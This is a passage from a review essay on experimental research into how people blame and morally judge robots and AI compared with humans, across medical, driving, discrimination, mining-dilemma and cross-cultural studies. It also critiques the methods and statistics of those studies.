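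Laakasuo and colleagues also had an anthropologist interview 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about the version in which a robot uses force. Most reacted with aversion or fear. Many thought so much about the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. Some said a human nurse would be worse because she would know what she was doing, but many said they could at least ask her for her reasons.

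Two thirds of the residents held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible and insisted that the robot was not. When they imagined a human nurse instead, about half held the nurse responsible. A person can therefore object strongly to what a robot does without blaming the robot. Low approval of a machine in a medical study does not show that people would blame it more than they would blame a human.

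### Crashes, errors and choices on the road

People's judgments of a car that deliberately hits one pedestrian to spare several may be a poor guide to their judgments of a car whose sensors fail. The agent in a trolley dilemma knows what will happen and chooses who dies, while in most car crashes a driver fails to see someone or reacts too late.

When each participant reads about only one driver, people tend to blame a machine more than a human for a crash. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) summarizes two studies with this result. Liu and Du found that people blamed an automated driver more for causing harm and thought its actions less acceptable. Hong also found more blame for automated drivers, and the difference grew with the amount of harm. Hong suggests that people identify with the human driver and partly forgive the mistake. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult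 situations* also reports more blame for machines when a driver's error clearly caused the crash.

The difference reverses when a human and a machine share the car and both make a mistake. People blamed the human more in the study that the Max Planck Institute summarized, which appears to be *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018). The paper compares cars that have a main driver and a second driver who can take over. In the stories where both are at fault, the main driver makes a mistake and the second fails to correct it.

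The researchers also tested cars with two human drivers and cars with two machine drivers. When both drivers in these cars made a mistake, participants blamed them about equally. So the machine's role as main driver or backup can't by itself explain why it was blamed less in a car shared with a human.

The two kinds of study may disagree because a human in the car gives people somebody else to blame. It is also unclear whom participants had in mind when they blamed the machine. In part of the results, the researchers label the two sides "User" and "Industry," so participants may have been comparing a driver with a carmaker. People do not always judge a machine more leniently when a human appears in the same scenario, though, since Meier and colleagues found equal treatment in that situation.

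These results are only weak evidence of how people judge deliberate choices by cars. Bigman and Gray asked only whether a car's computer should make life-and-death decisions, not how it should decide. Hidalgo and colleagues' story about a falling tree is closer to such a choice, but a driver who swerves to avoid a tree hasn't weighed one life against another.

### Discrimination and other offenses

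When a manager turns down an applicant because of her race, people object to the manager's prejudice as well as to the lost job, but a machine can produce the same result without being prejudiced. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, cite a study in which Bigman, Waytz and colleagues found that people take less offense at discrimination by a machine than by a human. They attribute this to people's reluctance to think of a machine as prejudiced.

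The results for blame are less clear than those for offense. Stuart and Kneer describe an experiment by Hong and Williams in which a human or an AI made a parole decision based on racist assumptions. Participants blamed the two equally and held them equally responsible. Similarly, moral judgments of humans and machines differed only slightly in Hidalgo and colleagues' scenarios about unfair hiring and policing. Prejudice may affect people's anger more than their judgments of how wrong or blameworthy the decision is.

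People may also hesitate to call a machine's bias a moral matter. Stuart and Kneer mention a study by Shank and DeSanti about an AI that judged a beauty contest and chose almost exclusively lighter-skinned women. Participants were generally willing to call the outcome wrong, but fewer than half said a moral violation had occurred.

Maninger and Shank compared a wider range of offenses. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each concern, they wrote short scenes with either a human or a machine as the offender. For example, a weight-loss kiosk tells a woman that she looks fat in her jeans, or a robot referee makes bad calls to help its favorite team. In their second study, 281 participants each rated six scenes on a scale from 1 to 5.

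Averaged over all the scenes, participants thought the humans' behavior slightly more wrong than the machines' (3.56 against 3.41). The difference was significant for harming others and for defying authority, but there was almost none for unfairness (p = .897). People may therefore excuse a machine for an insult but not for cheating.

Of the participants, 56% classified the behavior as a violation of authority when a human ignored or walked away from a boss, compared with 21% when a machine did so to its user. This isn't quite a fair test of whether people hold machines to a different norm, because a user is not a boss. A closer match would be a robot that ignores the manager who runs its department.

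Maninger and Shank report less blame for machines than for humans across all six concerns. Except in the scenes about harm, blame for a machine also depended more on whether people thought it acted intentionally and could have changed the outcome. These findings are the opposite of those for lone drivers in crashes. The offenses include insults, bribes and disloyalty, for which motives usually matter more than in an accident.

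### Less blame when people fall ill

Stuart and Kneer directly tested the effects of knowledge and outcome with a story about a potato farm, where Jarvis uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company working as a subcontractor, or a robot "which can make its own decisions." Jarvis knows about the pollution in half of the versions. The outcome depends on the weather, with many people becoming seriously ill in a dry season but nobody in a rainy one, because the fertilizer washes out.

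The 513 American participants rated wrongness and blame from 1 to 7. Average wrongness did not differ significantly between the employee, the company and the robot (p = .758). Ratings depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Participants attributed similar knowledge to all three. They did not prefer weaker descriptions for the robot, such as that it only "had information" about the pollution, when these were offered.

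They nevertheless blamed the robot less, most clearly when people fell ill. Participants who read that the robot had caused illness blamed it less than those who read that it had caused none. Stuart and Kneer call this an inverse outcome effect, because people usually blame a human more when the outcome is worse.

The evidence that harm lowers blame for a robot is weak. The drop was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't (p = .078), with about 43 people reading each version. There is much stronger evidence that the outcome affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the employee and the company (p < .001). Harm increased blame for the employee when he did not know about the pollution, but it did not increase blame for the robot.

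This is a problem for Hidalgo and colleagues' claim that people judge machines by their outcomes. If they did, a robot that made many people ill should have received more blame than one that got lucky with the weather. Hidalgo and colleagues based their claim on wrongness rather than blame, but the wrongness ratings here don't support it either, because the outcome had only a small effect on them and knowledge had a large one.

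In an earlier version of the paper, Stuart and Kneer propose that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. When nobody gets hurt, people have less need to find one and can blame the robot freely. They also suggest that people assign blame to change behavior, and that after real harm they would rather change the behavior of the humans behind the robot. Both ideas imply that blame moves from the robot to someone else. Stuart and Kneer didn't ask how much participants blamed the farm or the robot's makers, so their data can't show whether it does.

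### Is there a rule behind the results?

The table shows how people judged the machine compared with a human.

| Case | Judgment | Machine compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor turns off a coma patient's ventilator | Approval | Lower |
| Nurse forces a patient to take medicine | Approval | Lower |
| Nurse respects the patient's refusal | Approval | No clear difference |
| Lone driver causes a crash | Blame | More |
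| Human and machine share a car and both make a mistake | Blame | Less |
| Discrimination | Offense taken | Less |
| Racist parole decision | Blame | No clear difference |
| Subordinate defies authority | Wrongness | Less wrong |
| Fertilizer pollutes the groundwater | Blame | Less |

Both low and high expectations of a machine's competence can explain disapproval. People may disapprove of an AI doctor's decisions because they think it is a poor doctor, or because they expect machines to be nearly perfect and a mistake then seems inexcusable. A researcher who can choose between these explanations can account for almost any result afterwards. But low expectations alone don't explain why people objected to a competent robot nurse, and high expectations alone don't explain why they blamed the machine less when both drivers of a shared car made a mistake.

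Intention explains people's judgments better outside medicine. If bad motives make an act worse and innocent ones excuse it, people should be less offended when a machine without motives discriminates and less sympathetic when it crashes. The farm story is an exception, because when Jarvis did not know about the pollution and people fell ill, participants blamed the human more than the robot, even though his mistake was innocent. Intention also can't explain why people disapprove of a robot doctor who turns off a ventilator, since neither the robot nor a human doctor means any harm.

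Respect for a patient's autonomy fits the forced medication case well. It fits the coma story only if turning off the ventilator overrides Andy's will, but the story doesn't indicate what he wants, and keeping him on a ventilator for years could override his will just as much. The case of the patient who asked to die is harder to explain with this rule, because all four treatments followed his wishes and participants still approved of the robot significantly less for three of them.

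The most promising explanation for the blame results may be that people blame a machine less when they can find a human to hold responsible. People blamed the machine more when it drove alone and less when a human shared the controls. The care-home residents held the doctor or the programmer responsible rather than the robot nurse. The farm results would also fit if participants looked harder for a responsible human once people had fallen ill. The parole decision fits less well, because people blamed the AI as much as the human even though somebody must have built or approved the biased system. Meier and colleagues' results don't fit.

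Researchers could test this by adding a supervisor to the story about a lone automated car, or by removing every human from the farm story, and asking participants how much they blame each party. They should also ask whether participants approve of the machine's decision. The researchers who ran the medical studies have suggested that people hold machines to stricter limits when a patient's life or will is at stake, but a participant who disapproves of the robot's decision may still blame the hospital.

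## Whether the pattern holds across countries

Much of the evidence comes from American participants, although the medical studies also included Czech and Finnish samples. Researchers have compared the United States most directly with Japan. In the first Japanese study, *Japanese Students Apply Same Moral Norms to Humans and Robot Agents*, Komatsu (2016) used a translation of the mine story and did not find the blame pattern that Malle and colleagues had reported among Americans a year earlier. In 2021, Komatsu and colleagues did find it. Their Japanese participants blamed the robot more than the human for letting the four miners die.

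Komatsu and colleagues mention methodological differences between the 2016 study and the American one but don't list them. The use of students is an unlikely explanation, because one of the 2021 experiments also tested Japanese students and found a larger gap than the other did among older adults.

The translation may have mattered. In 2021, one professional translated a slightly improved version of the story into Japanese, and another translated it back into English without seeing the original. The researchers then revised the Japanese text to remove small discrepancies. Chance is another possibility. If the true gap in blame for inaction is a modest 0.36 standard deviations, an experiment in which 50 people read each version will fail to detect it more than half the time.

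### The mine story in Japan and the United States

For the first 2021 experiment, Komatsu and colleagues recruited adults with an average age of 46 through Yahoo! Japan's crowdsourcing service, and 503 gave usable answers. Of those who read about the robot, 64.7% said it was permissible to switch the train, compared with 54.8% of those who read about the human (p = .03). Participants blamed the robot and the human about equally for switching the train (36 and 38 points out of 100), but they blamed the robot more for leaving it alone (30 points compared with 22, d = 0.30). The difference in blame between robot and human thus changed by about 10 points depending on the decision (d = 0.18), but this interaction was just short of statistical significance (p = .06).

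This experiment had no American participants, so the researchers compared its results with the 2015 data. They then ran a second experiment in both countries at once, using a story they expected to divide people more evenly. In the story, the agent can stop a runaway train by opening a chute and dropping a load of coal onto the tracks, but a miner will fall through with the coal and die. The main analysis covered 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans from Mechanical Turk.

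| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible for the human to open the chute | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Permissible for the robot to open the chute | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Extra blame for the robot if it does nothing (d) | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Japanese participants were 11 percentage points more permissive toward the robot than toward the human, while Americans were 2 points less permissive toward it. The difference between the countries was significant (p = .04), but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 25 points, so its size is very uncertain.

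Nearly all of that difference comes from judgments of the human. The share of Japanese participants who would let a man open the chute was 17 points lower than the American share, but for the robot the shares were only 4 points apart. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted that only the Japanese would judge the two agents differently. They cite Awad and colleagues, who found that people in Japan are somewhat more reluctant to sacrifice one person for several. Awad and colleagues attribute this to low relational mobility, meaning that people tend to keep the same relationships for life. Sacrificing somebody may seem worse where relationships last, but a robot has no such relationships, so people should be less reluctant to let it act.

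The results fit this explanation, but the researchers don't report measuring anyone's relational mobility. They also suggest that the chute story revealed a cultural difference because it is a harder dilemma. However, the Japanese gap barely changed between the two stories (10 and 11 points), while the American gap went from 8 points in 2015 to −2. The 2015 figure had a margin of error of about 16 points.

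The idea that people apply the same norms to humans and robots therefore fits the American data better than the Japanese, contrary to the 2016 paper's title. Chen and Xie's American participants showed no gap in permissibility either, while both large Japanese samples were more permissive toward the robot.

### No significant difference is not sameness

Komatsu and colleagues compared the effect on blame in Japan and the United States and found no significant interaction with culture. The effect was nonsignificant among Americans, but without a significant difference in that direct comparison, this result does not show that the effect exists in Japan but not in the United States.

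The results also don't establish that the effect is the same in both countries. If about half of each group read each decision, the Japanese blame gap is 0.18 standard deviations larger than the American one, with an interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.52. The American gap could therefore be somewhat larger, or the Japanese gap could be larger by half a standard deviation. If Americans really blamed humans and robots equally for inaction and the true Japanese gap were 0.42, an experiment of this size would still fail to find a significant difference between the countries about a third of the time.

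The full agent-by-decision interaction is even harder to compare between countries, because it depends on four averages in each. The margin of error on the difference between the two countries' interactions was roughly 15 points, nearly twice the 8-point interaction, so one country's interaction could be far larger than the other's without the test detecting it.

Komatsu and colleagues reply that their finding of similarity is more than a failure to find a difference, because the same experiment detected cultural differences in norms, in trust and in how readily people treat a robot as a moral agent. This shows that the data were not too noisy to reveal any cultural differences. But detecting an overall difference between two countries, such as in trust, takes far fewer participants than detecting a difference between two interactions.

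Their other evidence that the gap is similar in the two countries is better. Among participants who had called opening the chute permissible and then learned that the agent refrained, the robot was blamed more than the human by 0.58 standard deviations in Japan and 0.51 in the United States. These groups were small, and they were no longer random samples, because more Japanese participants had found the act permissible for the robot than for the human. Two earlier American samples that read the chute story also showed gaps of 0.43 and 0.42, almost exactly the overall Japanese figure. The American estimate of 0.24 may therefore be unusually low.

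Komatsu (2022) goes much further in *なぜロボットは日常生活に普及しないのか*, an article for general readers on why robots have not become part of daily life. He writes that the blame result appeared in exactly the same form in both countries, and calls it a universal human reaction to robots, unaffected by culture. Data from two countries can't support a claim about all people, and in one of them the result was not significant on its own.

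### A war crime in three countries

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) added Germany to the comparison. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that an autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which nobody can justly be held responsible. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is either an experienced human or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions."

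After exclusions, the sample was 103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans, all recruited through crowdsourcing platforms. Each participant read one version in their native language, then rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general each were for the deaths. Participants did not rate how much anyone should be punished, despite the paper's title.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether a human or an AI carried it out (p = .207), and this did not vary significantly by country. But they held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, and the general more responsible when he sent the AI. The table shows these differences in standard deviations.

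| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot held more responsible than AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General held more responsible if the pilot is an AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The average responsibility participants assigned to the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions. This supports the idea that people blame a machine less when they can hold a human responsible instead. The studies of farms and shared cars gave only indirect evidence for this, but Kneer and Christen asked about both parties. In all three countries, participants held an AI pilot less responsible than a human pilot, and they held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The shift was incomplete, since participants held a general who sent an AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself.

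This result is the opposite of the mine result, in which people blamed the robot more, but the stories differ too much for the two to contradict each other. The pilot was sent by a superior and commits an atrocity that nobody would excuse, while the repairman hesitates over a tragic choice and has no superior in the story.

Kneer and Christen describe their results as showing "astonishing homogeneity" across the three cultures. The effects do go in the same direction in all three, but their sizes may differ. The reduction in the pilot's responsibility was about twice as large in Germany as in the United States, and the test for a difference among the countries gave p = .088. With only about fifty people per version in each country, that result doesn't settle whether the size of the effect varies by country. A difference of 0.60 between Germans and Americans would be larger than almost any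 human-robot asymmetry in the mining experiments.

### Everyday dilemmas in Japan

*ユーザのロボットに対する本音を日常的モラルジレンマ課題によって炙り出す手法の提案* (Komatsu, 2023), a final report on a research grant, describes two Japanese studies that used more ordinary dilemmas than deciding whom a train will kill. Neither study produced the blame pattern found with the mine dilemma.

In one scenario, a guard at a national museum is on duty on the last day of a special exhibition. Just before closing time, an old woman arrives who is so ill that she needed a doctor's special permission to leave the hospital. She has long dreamed of seeing a painting that reminds her of her late husband. Letting her in would delay closing and might lead the French museum that lent the painting to complain about security. Participants more often said that a human guard should let her in and that a robot guard should refuse.

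Participants nevertheless blamed the human and the robot alike, both more for admitting the woman than for turning her away. The American mining data are usually taken to show the opposite, that people apply the same norms to humans and robots but blame them differently. Komatsu infers that people expect both agents to follow something like an order from above. If so, participants blamed the human guard for an act of kindness, even though many of them had wanted him to admit the woman.

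The other study describes a patient in his seventies who has two months to live and hopes to attend his grandchild's first day of school in three months. A medical robot or a human assistant either gives him the accurate prognosis or tells him he has six months. Most participants wanted both the robot and the human to be honest, and they blamed both more for lying than for telling the truth. Komatsu gives no sample sizes for either study, so it is hard to judge how large a difference in blame between robots and humans the studies could have failed to detect.

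The museum result suggests that Japanese participants want humans to bend rules and machines to keep them. Tanibe (2026), in *規範が競合する場面での人工知能の判断に対する市民の期待*, tested that idea with a driving scenario. In January 2023, 221 people in Japan who drive at least once a week imagined being stuck behind a car that keeps to the 50 km/h limit while most of the traffic is doing 60 or more. Some were told the car was fully self-driving, while the others were given a version that didn't say who was driving or mention AI.

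Participants did not judge the self-driving car significantly more favorably (p = .196) or less unfavorably (p = .329) than the ordinary car for obeying the limit. Their views on whether the flow of traffic should come before the law also did not differ significantly between drivers and designers of self-driving cars (p = .760). In an exploratory analysis, people who usually match the speed of other cars gave the self-driving car a higher positive rating than the ordinary one (3.95 against 3.47 out of 7). This difference appeared on only one of three measures, and the interaction was barely significant (p = .046).

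Tanibe suggests that some participants may have held the passenger responsible for the self-driving car's settings. The story may also have been a poor test. Participants' average answers were near the middle of the scale, so they did not share a strong norm of keeping up with traffic.

In Japan, people judged a robot by a different norm than a human in the mine and museum dilemmas, but not in the bedside dilemma, and the road dilemma gave no clear difference. If the story matters this much within one country, comparing a Japanese study of one dilemma with an American study of another can reveal little about culture. In *ロボットに対する道徳的認識を板挟み型モラルジレンマ課題によって探求する手法の提案*, Komatsu outlines a better comparison, which he planned with Malle. They selected ten dilemmas and aimed to survey people in Japan and the United States in the 2024 fiscal year. As of December 2024, the project had listed no findings.

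### Country or sample?

Even when two samples read the same story, a difference between them may have little to do with culture. In the chute experiment, the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21 who took part as coursework, while the Americans were paid online workers with an average age of 37. About 69% of the Japanese sample were men, compared with roughly half of the American sample. Any of these characteristics could explain the 13-point difference in the permissibility gap.

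Neither youth nor coursework seems to explain the difference, because the older crowdworkers in the first experiment showed almost the same permissibility gap as the students. Gender probably doesn't explain it either. The women in Armbruster and colleagues' study were the ones who accepted such harm more readily from a machine, so a sample with fewer women should have shown a smaller gap. A sample of American students would be a more direct check. Kneer and Christen matched their groups better, using paid online workers whose average ages were between 36 and 40 in all three countries.

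Language is harder to separate from culture because each national sample read a different language. Back-translation can catch mistakes, but a translated word may still be stronger or weaker than the original. In his Japanese reports, Komatsu uses *hinan* for blame, a word that can also mean open criticism. Japanese participants in the chute experiment gave less blame overall than Americans (27 points against 37), and they may have been more lenient or just more hesitant to endorse criticizing someone. Such hesitancy wouldn't by itself create a gap between blame for humans and blame for robots, but it could change the gap's size if openly criticizing a machine seems less rude. Testing bilingual people in both languages would help show how much the wording matters.

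Familiarity with AI could also differ between countries, but Komatsu and colleagues asked about impressions of robots rather than experience with them. Japanese participants trusted the robot slightly more than Americans did (6.5 versus 6.0 out of 10) and credited robots with more memory and self-control, but these answers did not predict the difference in norms. The experiments also predate the widespread use of generative AI, which Tanibe thinks may weaken people's sense that an AI is a machine. The Japanese and American results from 2021 may therefore not describe either country now.

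Neither of the direct comparisons between countries included participants from China, India, Africa or Latin America. Kneer and Christen acknowledge that their three samples all come from educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and recommend testing many more cultures and languages. Online recruitment also leaves out people who have no internet access or don't do paid surveys.

Komatsu and colleagues expected blame to work similarly everywhere because it depends on reasoning about causes, intentions and mental states, which they say varies little between cultures. But one of the two works they cite for this, a 2016 paper by Barrett and colleagues, reports in its title "fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment" among small-scale societies. Kneer and Christen cite the same paper as evidence that moral judgments sometimes differ between cultures. If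 people blame a human less for inaction because they consider his state of mind, the gap in blame between human and robot should shrink in societies that give state of mind less weight.

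## What kind of machine people imagine

The mine story gives few details about the robot, so one participant may picture a metal arm on wheels and another an android from a film. If people judge those two machines differently, the size of any human-robot asymmetry depends partly on which one most participants picture.

People distinguish sharply between real machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) showed 975 Americans pictures and short descriptions of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, such as a rock, a cat and a corporation. Each participant rated half of them from 0 to 100 on how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. The average of the two ratings was 23 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner, about the same as for a crab. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving software scored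 55, about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT scored close to a cat. An adult human scored 94. The gap between the vacuum cleaner and the car was therefore not much smaller than the gap between the car and the human.

Cleverness alone doesn't explain these scores. Participants rated Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, highest of the 14 systems for planning and self-control but fairly low for moral responsibility. It may matter more that a car, unlike a game-playing program, can run somebody over. Participants rated each system in general, not after a particular act, so we can't infer how they would judge it in a dilemma.

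### Drawings in the mine

In 2016, Malle and Scheutz tested whether a robot's looks change how people judge its decision. They illustrated the mine story with a drawing of a repairman, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI that watches the mine through cameras. The text about the two robots was identical. The table shows how many more points of blame, out of 100, each agent got for intervening than for doing nothing. A minus sign means the agent got more blame for doing nothing.

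| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Mechanical robot | −7 | 13 | −5 |

In the first experiment, which had 633 participants, the pattern of blame differed significantly between the human and the mechanical robot (p = .014). The humanoid robot got about 10 points more blame for intervening, and its pattern did not differ significantly from the human's. Malle and Scheutz concluded that the asymmetry holds only for robots that look mechanical.

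That conclusion requires a direct comparison of the two robots, and the difference between them was not significant in the first experiment (p = .11). Malle and Scheutz report that the second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the asymmetry. In the third, with 423 participants, the mechanical robot again differed from the human, but only weakly (p = .08). A robot's appearance may well matter in this story, but the evidence is weak.

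The third experiment also included versions without pictures, in which participants blamed the human about 31 points more for intervening than for doing nothing, and blamed the robot equally for both. Malle and Scheutz report p = .031 for this difference, which matches a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test would give about .06. The robot without a picture got roughly the same pattern of blame as the mechanical one, so they inferred that people who read the word "robot" imagine a mechanical one. They don't report asking participants what they had pictured.

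Human likeness can't be the whole explanation either. The stationary AI looked the least human of the four, but participants showed much the same pattern of blame for it as for the repairman. Malle and Scheutz suspected that most people had no clear idea what an "AI" was, and so judged it by what would be right or wrong for anyone.

Some results changed with details unrelated to the machine. In the first experiment, the asymmetry in blame disappeared when the agent decided to "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of to "switch" it. The difference in wrongness judgments reversed with the number of drawings. With one drawing, 14% of participants thought the mechanical robot had acted wrongly, compared with 27% for the human. With five drawings, it was 27% for the robot and 20% for the human. Malle and Scheutz had not expected this reversal (p = .02), and with so many possible comparisons,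 it may be due to chance.

Outside moral dilemmas, human likeness may simply increase blame. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites a study by Hinds and colleagues in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one when a task failed.

### Robots that look almost human

Many people find a robot creepy when it looks almost human. Roboticists call this the uncanny valley, because a graph of how much people like robots against how human the robots look dips at that point. *Moral Uncanny Valley* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis, 2021) tested whether the dip extends to moral judgments. Participants read several dilemmas in which an agent either sacrificed somebody to save more people or refused to, and rated how moral the decision was from 1 to 7. A picture beside the text showed a man, Honda's plainly robotic Asimo, the android Sonny from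 the film *I, Robot*, or "iClooney," a blend of Sonny and a human face.

Participants rated the decisions of Sonny and iClooney lower than the same decisions by the man and Asimo. The difference was about 0.7 points among 150 visitors to a Finnish library and 0.4 points among 398 online participants. It did not clearly depend on whether the agent made the sacrifice. Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that people accept moral choices about equally from a human and an obviously mechanical robot, and give lower ratings only to the robots in between. If so, whether a study finds a human-robot asymmetry could depend on which picture the researcher chooses.

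Laakasuo's 2023 follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, only partly supports this. In its first study, 624 people saw full-body photographs of a man or one of four real robots, two of which people find creepy. When the agent sacrificed someone, participants rated the creepy robots' decision as less moral (p = .04), as in 2021. But when the agent refused, they rated the creepy robots' decision as more moral (p = .02), which Laakasuo had not predicted. The agent's appearance made no significant difference when ratings were averaged over both decisions, which is how the 2021 study had found its effect.

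An almost human look is also unlikely to be the cause, because one of the two creepy robots looks very mechanical, and it contributed most to the result. Adjusting for how creepy participants found each agent removed the effect for sacrifices but not for refusals.

The second study used computer-generated faces that earlier tests had found not to produce an uncanny valley. As expected, the 221 participants judged the faces alike, but the result is imprecise and barely compatible with an effect as large as the one in the 2021 online study. The decision itself also made no significant difference, although it had the largest effect on ratings in the first study, so these participants may have been harder to influence in general.

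The 2016 and 2023 results conflict. In 2016, Malle and Scheutz's participants blamed a mechanical robot more for doing nothing, while in 2023 Laakasuo's approved most of inaction when the robot was creepy, even if it looked mechanical. Laakasuo thinks the conflict comes from the dilemmas, because his involve the agent personally in the killing, as the footbridge dilemma does. But his participants also saw photographs instead of drawings, and rated how moral the decision was instead of how much blame the agent deserved. Testing these differences separately would show which matters.

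### Planning, feeling and the word "robot"

A description can also change what kind of mind people think a machine has. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, participants read about "Alice," who was described as either a human or one of four machines, each with high or low agency and a high or low capacity to feel. They then rated the harm, intention and wrongness of Alice's actions, such as giving women lower raises.

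The researchers fitted equations giving wrongness (W) as a function of harm (H) and intention (I), as Hidalgo and colleagues had done in their book. All three range from 0 to 1.

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- High-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI
- Low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

For a terrible accident that Alice did not intend, H is 1 and I is 0. The predicted wrongness is 0.37 for the human, 0.41 for the high-agency machine and 0.58 for the low-agency one. If she fully intended the same harm, the figures are 0.96, 0.95 and 0.80. People judge a low-agency machine more harshly than a human for an accident but less harshly for deliberate harm, and greater agency removes most of both differences. Averaged over all levels of harm and intention, the difference from judgments of the human is about 0.07 for the low-agency machine and 0.03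 for the high-agency one.

The capacity to feel does not appear in these equations because the researchers kept only terms that were significant in two versions of their analysis. One of the terms for feeling was significant in one version. They therefore found no consistent effect of feeling, which is a weaker result than finding no effect. Among the 14 real systems that Ladak and colleagues studied, perceived feeling predicted moral responsibility about as strongly as perceived planning did. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to dismiss feeling yet.

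A label alone can make a machine seem more capable of planning and choosing. For *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short reports of accidents. In one, either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" is moving a sharp metal rod along the production line when the rod impales a factory worker in the shoulder. The two versions of each report were otherwise the same, and each participant read four reports about robots and four about machines.

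In the first study, 145 participants blamed the robots 0.29 points more than the machines on a seven-point scale. In the second, 143 participants blamed them 0.35 points more. Both groups also thought the robots had more agency. The second group thought that neither robots nor machines could feel much, so perceived feeling can't explain the extra blame. But the label changed two things at once, so "autonomous" may have mattered more than "robot."

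In a third study, Dawtry and Callan described a military robot that kills a girl during a raid. Participants blamed the robot more when it had better sensors and needed less human oversight (3.5 against 2.9 points, d = 0.33). That difference would be about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Komatsu and colleagues' participants blamed a robot more than a human by roughly the same amount for letting the miners die. Describing a robot as more capable can therefore change blame about as much as replacing a human with a robot.

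Greater agency raised blame for the robots in the accident reports, but it made people judge Alice's accidents less wrong. Both results can be right because blame and wrongness are different judgments. Agency makes a machine a better candidate for blame, since it makes little sense to blame something that can't choose. It also lets people take seriously the idea that the machine meant no harm, which can make an accident seem less wrong.

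### Guilty minds in machines

Criminal law usually requires a guilty act to come with a guilty mind. Stuart and Kneer say the clearest cases combine a desire to cause harm with knowledge that the act will cause it. They study knowledge because attributing it to a machine is less controversial than attributing desire. In their farm story, participants attributed about as much knowledge to the robot Jarvis as to the employee.

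A second experiment tested how much this depends on the robot. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, gave 347 Americans a version in which Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that a new fertilizer will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. Jarvis came in three forms:

- A simple robot with concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health."
- A more capable robot that has those missing concepts, can hold a conversation and forms hypotheses about what people are thinking.
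- An advanced robot that also has something like human emotions.

Participants were much less willing to say that the simple robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less. The other two robots did not differ significantly on either question, so adding quasi-emotions made no clear difference. Participants judged all three robots' actions about equally wrong. Researchers who asked only about wrongness would therefore have missed the large difference in blame.

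Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start blaming a machine for recklessness once it can understand other minds. But their capable robot also has the concept of human health, which the less capable one lacks. A robot without that concept can hardly know that it is endangering anyone's health, so participants may simply have inferred that the less capable robot didn't know about the risk. Testing a robot that understands pollution and health but not people's thoughts would separate the two explanations.

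The verbs in a story can also suggest a guilty mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments on how people judge humans and robots whose actions turn out well or badly. When the stories used words that refer to mental states, participants held both the human and the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. They also thought the human had acted more intentionally when the consequences were bad, but made no such distinction for the robot.

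The researchers then removed the descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, and the pattern reversed. Participants now attributed more intention and gave more praise to both the human and the robot when the consequences were good. The researchers suggest that people assume the best about an agent unless the story mentions a blameworthy state of mind.

People therefore judged the intentions of humans and robots differently with one wording but not the other. The researchers changed the stories and the question together, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more. Either way, a writer who has a robot "decide" or "want" something assumes part of what the experiment is meant to test.

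### Why one description is not enough

A study that uses one description of one robot measures only how people judge that robot. Suppose people blame robots 5 points more than they blame humans on average, across all the ways a writer could describe a robot, but the gap varies between descriptions with a standard deviation of 10 points. A study with a single description could easily find a gap of 15 points, or 5 points in the opposite direction. Recruiting thousands more participants would only measure the gap for that description more precisely. With 24 descriptions and plenty of participants, the estimate would usually fall within about 4 points of the true average.

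This is a problem for any claim about machines in general that rests on the mine story. The researchers changed how the agent stops the train and tried several drawings, but the experiments published in 2016 and 2021 kept the phrase "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot." Those experiments can support a conclusion about the robots people imagine when they read that phrase. Extending the conclusion to medical software or a delivery drone requires assuming that the description makes little difference, but the experiments on capability and labels suggest that it matters, at least for blame.

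One could defend the vague phrase on the grounds that it captures people's default idea of a robot. That would justify a claim about the default, provided researchers found out what it is. An engineer still could not use the claim to predict how people will judge a particular robot with a known shape and abilities.

Dawtry and Callan show a better way to support a general claim. They analyzed their 24 accidents as a sample from a larger set of possible accidents, so their margin of error includes variation between stories as well as between people. But their first two studies did not include a human who caused the same accident. To apply their method to human-robot asymmetries, researchers would need to write many stories, describe several machines in each and match every machine with a human.

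### Have chatbots changed the answers?

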